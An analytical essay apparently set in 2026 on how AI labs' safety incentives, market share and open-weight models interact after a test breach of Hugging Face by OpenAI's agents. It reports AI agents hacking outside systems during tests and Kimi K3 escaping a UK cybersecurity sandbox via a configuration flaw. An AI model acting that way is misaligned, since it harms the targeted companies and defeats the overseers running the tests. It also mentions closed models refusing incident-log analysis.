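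Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect on recruitment is real but sees two problems. Candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they rejected. More seriously, Anthropic is also racing to build the most powerful AI, which encourages its competitors to race too. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks a company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but would still have some in second place.

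### Signs of caution that outsiders can check

Release dates show little sign of the slowdown that the heads of the labs endorsed. By 17 November, nine weeks after the endorsement, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked them the two best models available. OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025, and it took about as long to go from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, despite two pauses.

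However, a lab can release a model it mostly trained before a pause, so the effect on releases might not appear until 2027. Amodei had also said that pacing did not mean halting progress. A lab can be more careful about what a model may do without delaying its release. For example, OpenAI said on 1 September that it would restrict access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

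The length of testing would be a more direct measure, but labs rarely publish it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time some testers got from months to days. No comparable figures seem to exist for models released after the breach, so nobody outside the labs can say whether testers now get more time. The evaluators working inside Anthropic could say whether that is true there, if the company lets them publish their findings.

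The evidence on safety staffing is mixed. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's AI-written summary of news reports, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*. The change could have spread the same work across more people or left nobody clearly responsible. Safety headcounts from before and after the change would help settle this, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published them.

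Published thresholds had a visible effect at least once, when OpenAI held back work on Astra because the model might have reached the "critical" level. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that contains this threshold, much of which dated from 2023, and said the new version would extend its safeguards. If the new version also raises the "critical" threshold, OpenAI might not pause work on another model with Astra's abilities.

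## Open-weight models as the alternative

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to hacking incidents during tests. A business that distrusted all three could still download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines.

In the earlier break-even calculation, customers who lost faith in every lab gave up AI altogether. Many businesses can't do that, so they would stay, but open-weight models let them leave the labs and keep using AI. In the three-company example, B won 1,200 customers from A and lost 500 when 1% of its customers left. Suppose that a quarter of those 1,200 now choose an open model instead of B, and that 2% of B's customers leave. B then wins 900 customers and loses 1,000, so its net gain of 700 becomes a net loss of 100.

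Open-weight models also give critics of closed labs an alternative to point to, but they make blame harder to assign because the fault may lie with the developer, someone who altered the model or whoever ran it. OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents because it had an internal alert and records of the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). If someone had attacked Hugging Face with an altered open model on a rented server, the developer would have had no such records, and Delangue might not have had anyone to ask for those resources.

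### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events after Anthropic's closed models refused to do so. Hugging Face says its AI agents reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the stolen credentials in the log never went to another company.

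Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of model drew even more attention than the attack. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) treats the episode as a sign of how entangled the American and Chinese AI industries are, since an American company used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 because of Anthropic's safeguards, not because it distrusted OpenAI. It didn't yet know whose model had attacked it. Anthropic lost the work even though it had no part in the breach, and it may have had little choice about the safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says the Trump administration had made limits on cyber abilities a condition of releasing the leading American models.

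Hugging Face advised other companies to prepare for attacks by having a capable model ready that they can run themselves. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". GLM-5.2 accepted requests that closed models blocked, which made it useful to Hugging Face and would make it useful to an attacker too.

### The alliance for open security tools

On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open security tools. Platformer counted more than 40 members. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* lists 37, and a later version of Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists about 120, including Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, nor is Z.ai or any other Chinese lab, although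 the statement uses Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as its main example.

The alliance argues that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own infrastructure. It accepts that people can misuse open models but says closed models carry similar risks.

Platformer calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, meant to present open models as safety tools while regulators consider restricting them. The timing supports this. Days earlier, Scott Bessent, a member of President Trump's cabinet, had raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese models because their makers allegedly trained them on the outputs of American ones. A coalition led by Nvidia answered with a public letter defending open weights. The alliance's own statement warns policymakers against "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems".

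Nvidia also has money at stake, since businesses that run their own models need chips. In August, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) linked to reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

Platformer's columnist may be biased too, because his fiancé works at Anthropic, a relationship he discloses. Anthropic did not sign the letter and has lobbied for restrictions on open models, though Dario Amodei says it doesn't want to ban them as a category. OpenAI signed the letter after publication, despite reportedly lobbying against Chinese open models.

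The alliance does offer software. For example, Nvidia has published a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit. But some of the contributions the alliance lists are older than the alliance itself, such as Safetensors, Hugging Face's format for storing model weights safely. The charge of lobbying would look weaker if the members released tools they would not have built anyway.

Lobbying can affect market share without any customer changing supplier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Nobody has shown that the alliance influenced that decision, but the breach gave opponents of a ban a vivid and timely example.

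### How many businesses have switched

Payment records show only a small shift towards open models. In August 2026, 3.6% of the businesses in Ramp's sample, and 6.4% of those spending on AI, paid for routing platforms, which pass requests to many models. Ramp says the share using open models is probably lower, because the platforms also sell access to closed ones. But the figure excludes businesses that run open models on their own machines, as Hugging Face did.

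Among businesses spending on AI, the share using these platforms grew steadily, from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July. It rose by about 0.26 percentage points a month before the breach and 0.3 a month between June and August. A rush away from closed labs would have increased the growth rate more.

Token counts show much faster growth in the use of open-weight models. Several companies run gateways, which pass requests from customers' software to AI models and record how many tokens each model handles. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers one gateway, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) follows its figures into August. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) covers another, run by the data company Databricks. OpenRouter published its own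 figures in *State of AI 2026*. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates use across American companies.

| Measure of open-model use | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses spending on AI that use routing platforms (Ramp's sample) | 5.8% (June 2026) | 6.4% (August 2026) |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | 28.4% (24 June 2026) | 62% (22 August 2026) |
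| Tokens on Databricks' gateway | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 31% (early December 2025) | 78% (late November 2026) |
| Tokens used by American companies (Menlo's estimate) | 11% (2025) | 19% (2026) |

The gateway figures are larger partly because a few heavy users can dominate them. A company whose agents run all day can use more tokens than thousands of small firms, but Ramp counts it as one business. Gateway customers can also switch models more easily than most companies. The Databricks figure covers only models that Databricks hosts.

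Open models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Menlo Ventures puts them at 4% of companies' spending on AI models. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Menlo found open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. At those prices, 19% of tokens should come to about 4% of spending, which matches Menlo's figure. On OpenRouter, where open models handle most of the tokens, closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the money.

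In Menlo's survey, Chinese models account for 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi models alone account for 61%, while Meta's Llama, the leading Western open model in the survey, accounts for 7%. Open models make up only 4% of American companies' total spending on AI models, however, so Chinese open models account for about 3.6% of the total.

### Price or trust

Most of the evidence points to price as the reason for switching. Open models were already growing fast before the breach, with their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rising from 11% in April to 29% in June. In early July, 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Chinese models had handled more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since February, up from an average of 4.5% in the first half of 2025. OpenRouter's analysts said that Chinese open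 models were 60% to 90% cheaper than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The jump at Vercel between June and August is harder to interpret because that period includes both the breach and Moonshot's July release of Kimi K3, which performed close to leading closed models. A business that moved its coding work to Kimi in August might have been worried about OpenAI, or might have been trying a good new model at a low price.

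Businesses also want control, and some distrust closed labs as business partners, which is different from fearing that a lab's model will escape. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) interviewed an executive at the software company SmartBear who was testing Chinese models to cut costs, get faster answers, and avoid the risk that a lab would build a product that competed with his. Nolan adds that companies running their own models can be more confident that nobody will train a competing product on their data.

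Nolan describes two companies that switched some of their work to models built from open-weight ones, for similar reasons. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model it built from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and said companies didn't need ever-larger, more expensive models. Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI, built a new model from Kimi K3 and reported that it outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Neither company is known to have mentioned the breach.

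The summer's events may also have strengthened businesses' desire for reliable access, another motive for choosing open-weight models. The US government suspended Fable in June, and Claude refused Hugging Face's requests in July. Neither can happen to a business with its own copy of a model. Asking customers only whether they "trust" closed labs would mix worry about losing access with fears about safety.

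Researchers could separate the effects of price and safety concerns by comparing customers of different labs on the same gateway. Between OpenAI's admission on 21 July and Anthropic's about ten days later, all customers faced the same prices for open models, but only OpenAI's customers had new reasons to distrust their supplier. If OpenAI's customers moved to open models faster than Anthropic's did, the breach would be a likely cause. Gateways that record daily use should have the data, but none seems to have published this comparison.

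### Incidents on the open side

Open-weight developers have had scandals too. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, and its app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Within days, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database online that anyone could read without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it.

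Italy's privacy regulator moved to block DeepSeek's app that month, and Australia and Taiwan soon barred government bodies from using DeepSeek. South Korea halted new downloads of the app from February to April. The main concern was that the app sent users' data to China.

This gave an advantage to other companies that offered the same model. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on the day Wiz published its findings, and the search company Perplexity ran the model on servers in the US and Europe. Their customers could use R1 without sending anything to DeepSeek. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the company didn't let its employees use the DeepSeek app, even though it was selling access to the model. Customers who distrust the maker of an open model can keep using it through another host, whereas with a closed model they usually have to switch to a different one. The customers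 an open model's developer loses may therefore go to companies that had no part in developing it.

It's unclear whether OpenAI or other closed labs also gained from DeepSeek's troubles. Any damage to DeepSeek among software developers did not last. By June 2026, it handled 22.6% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. Nolan cites a report that DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about ten times its total for 2025.

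Other harms come from people who download a model and misuse it. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were making child sexual abuse images with open image models on their own computers, where nobody could detect them. Runway, which had helped develop a popular version of the image model Stable Diffusion, removed its copy from Hugging Face in 2024, but other copies stayed in circulation. Competitors have little to gain from this kind of misuse because the offenders aren't looking for a safer product and the victims, as with Grok's images, aren't customers who can leave.

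Open-weight models have accidents too. In late July, Platformer observed that, as far as anyone knew, only closed models were breaking out of their test environments. In early August, Kimi K3 escaped from one during cybersecurity tests in the UK. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that the model used a configuration flaw to reach the internet and did no direct harm. The incident is a small example of divided blame, since Moonshot had trained the model but the flaw was in the test environment.

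The escape didn't stop businesses from buying Kimi. Menlo's survey, which ran from 8 to 26 September, a month after the escape, found that Kimi took 61% of American companies' spending on open models. There is no comparable figure from July, so Kimi might have done even better without the escape.

An incident involving an open model could also hurt companies that build on it. The American coding company Cursor, like Harvey, has based a product on a Chinese open model. Its customers might not know which model it uses, just as shoppers in the butter recall couldn't tell which dairy had supplied a shop's own brand.

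### Why Moonshot made its model worse at hacking

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, less than three months after K3's escape. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from its training text and from the practice tasks in which the model earns rewards. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without these cuts, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

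Moonshot's cuts lowered the share of tasks that the model solved from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The test scores fit this aim. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. The new Kimi model would have beaten that score without the cuts to its hacking ability, but the released version did not. However, Moonshot's rule depends on what others do, as a closed lab's competitor clause does. If DeepSeek published a better hacking model, Moonshot could release a better one too.

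Reputation may have played a part in the decision, since K3's escape had drawn scrutiny in August. Z.ai had no known escape of its own, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk. If Z.ai was also being cautious, reputation can't be the whole explanation, and both companies may have been responding to the same outside pressure. A delay can also be good for business, since customers have to buy access from the developer until they can download the model.

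Some of that pressure came from China's government. A week before Moonshot's announcement, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find security flaws. Moonshot must have decided what to train on before the draft was published, so the draft can't have caused that decision, but the company may have known or guessed what was coming.

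Access to the American market is also a plausible motive. In August, Nolan relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. Moonshot already had some bargaining power because, according to TechInformed, K3's licence requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with the company. But the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and Bessent had talked of sanctions. An American cloud company would find it easier to defend hosting a Chinese model if its maker had tried to limit its hacking skills.

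No direct evidence shows which motive mattered most. The cuts probably lost Moonshot few sales, because it kept the general coding skills that most customers pay for. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on one coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A company doesn't need a strong motive to take a precaution that loses it few sales, so the decision doesn't show that Moonshot would give up something its customers wanted.

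### What open models do to closed labs' incentives

Open models could put pressure on closed labs to avoid incidents by increasing what each lab loses when several fail together. In the earlier model of what it's worth to avoid an incident, two labs that fail together share the blame, and each loses only a fraction *m* of what it would have lost alone, because customers have nowhere better to go. If customers can move to an open model, *m* should rise. But *G*, a careful closed lab's gain from a rival's failure, should fall, because some of the rival's departing customers will choose open models instead.

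Suppose that *m* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and *G* falls to zero. As before, a lab loses 10 if it alone has an incident, and its rival has a 50% chance of an incident.

| Gain from a rival's incident without open models (*G*) | Value of avoiding an incident without open models | Value with open models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 | 11 | 9 |

Open models strengthen the case for caution in the first row and weaken it in the second. Among business customers, closed labs seem to have gained little from one another's incidents in 2026, which is closer to the first row. But few businesses seem to have moved to open models for safety reasons, so any effect on *m* has probably been small so far.

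Cheap open models also put pressure on closed labs' prices. Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index of AI ability, at 60% of the price. This pressure could leave closed labs with less money for testing and monitoring. They could instead compete on services that the developer of a downloaded model can't offer, such as watching for misuse and cutting off dangerous users. Customers would have to be willing to pay for those services, and the victims of misuse are often not customers.

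The more serious argument that open models weaken caution is that restricting a dangerous ability achieves little once anyone can download a model that has it. A closed lab that limited its own model's hacking ability, for example, would lose sales without hindering attackers much. An article in Lawfare argues that open models have come close enough to the leading ones to be extremely useful for cyberattacks. A closed lab could cite such models to justify weaker safeguards, and Google DeepMind's competitor clause already allows for this.

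The strength of this argument depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on individual hacking skills and on long simulated attacks. The Decoder reports that the institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, and that American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. The American estimate is less certain than it sounds, because K3's overall score came from a single test of 41 tasks, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

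Caution still has some value with a lag of that length. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies, those companies had a chance to repair flaws in their software before an open model could find them. But the lag was six to ten months at the start of 2025, so a closed lab that holds back a dangerous ability now gives defenders less time than it would have then.
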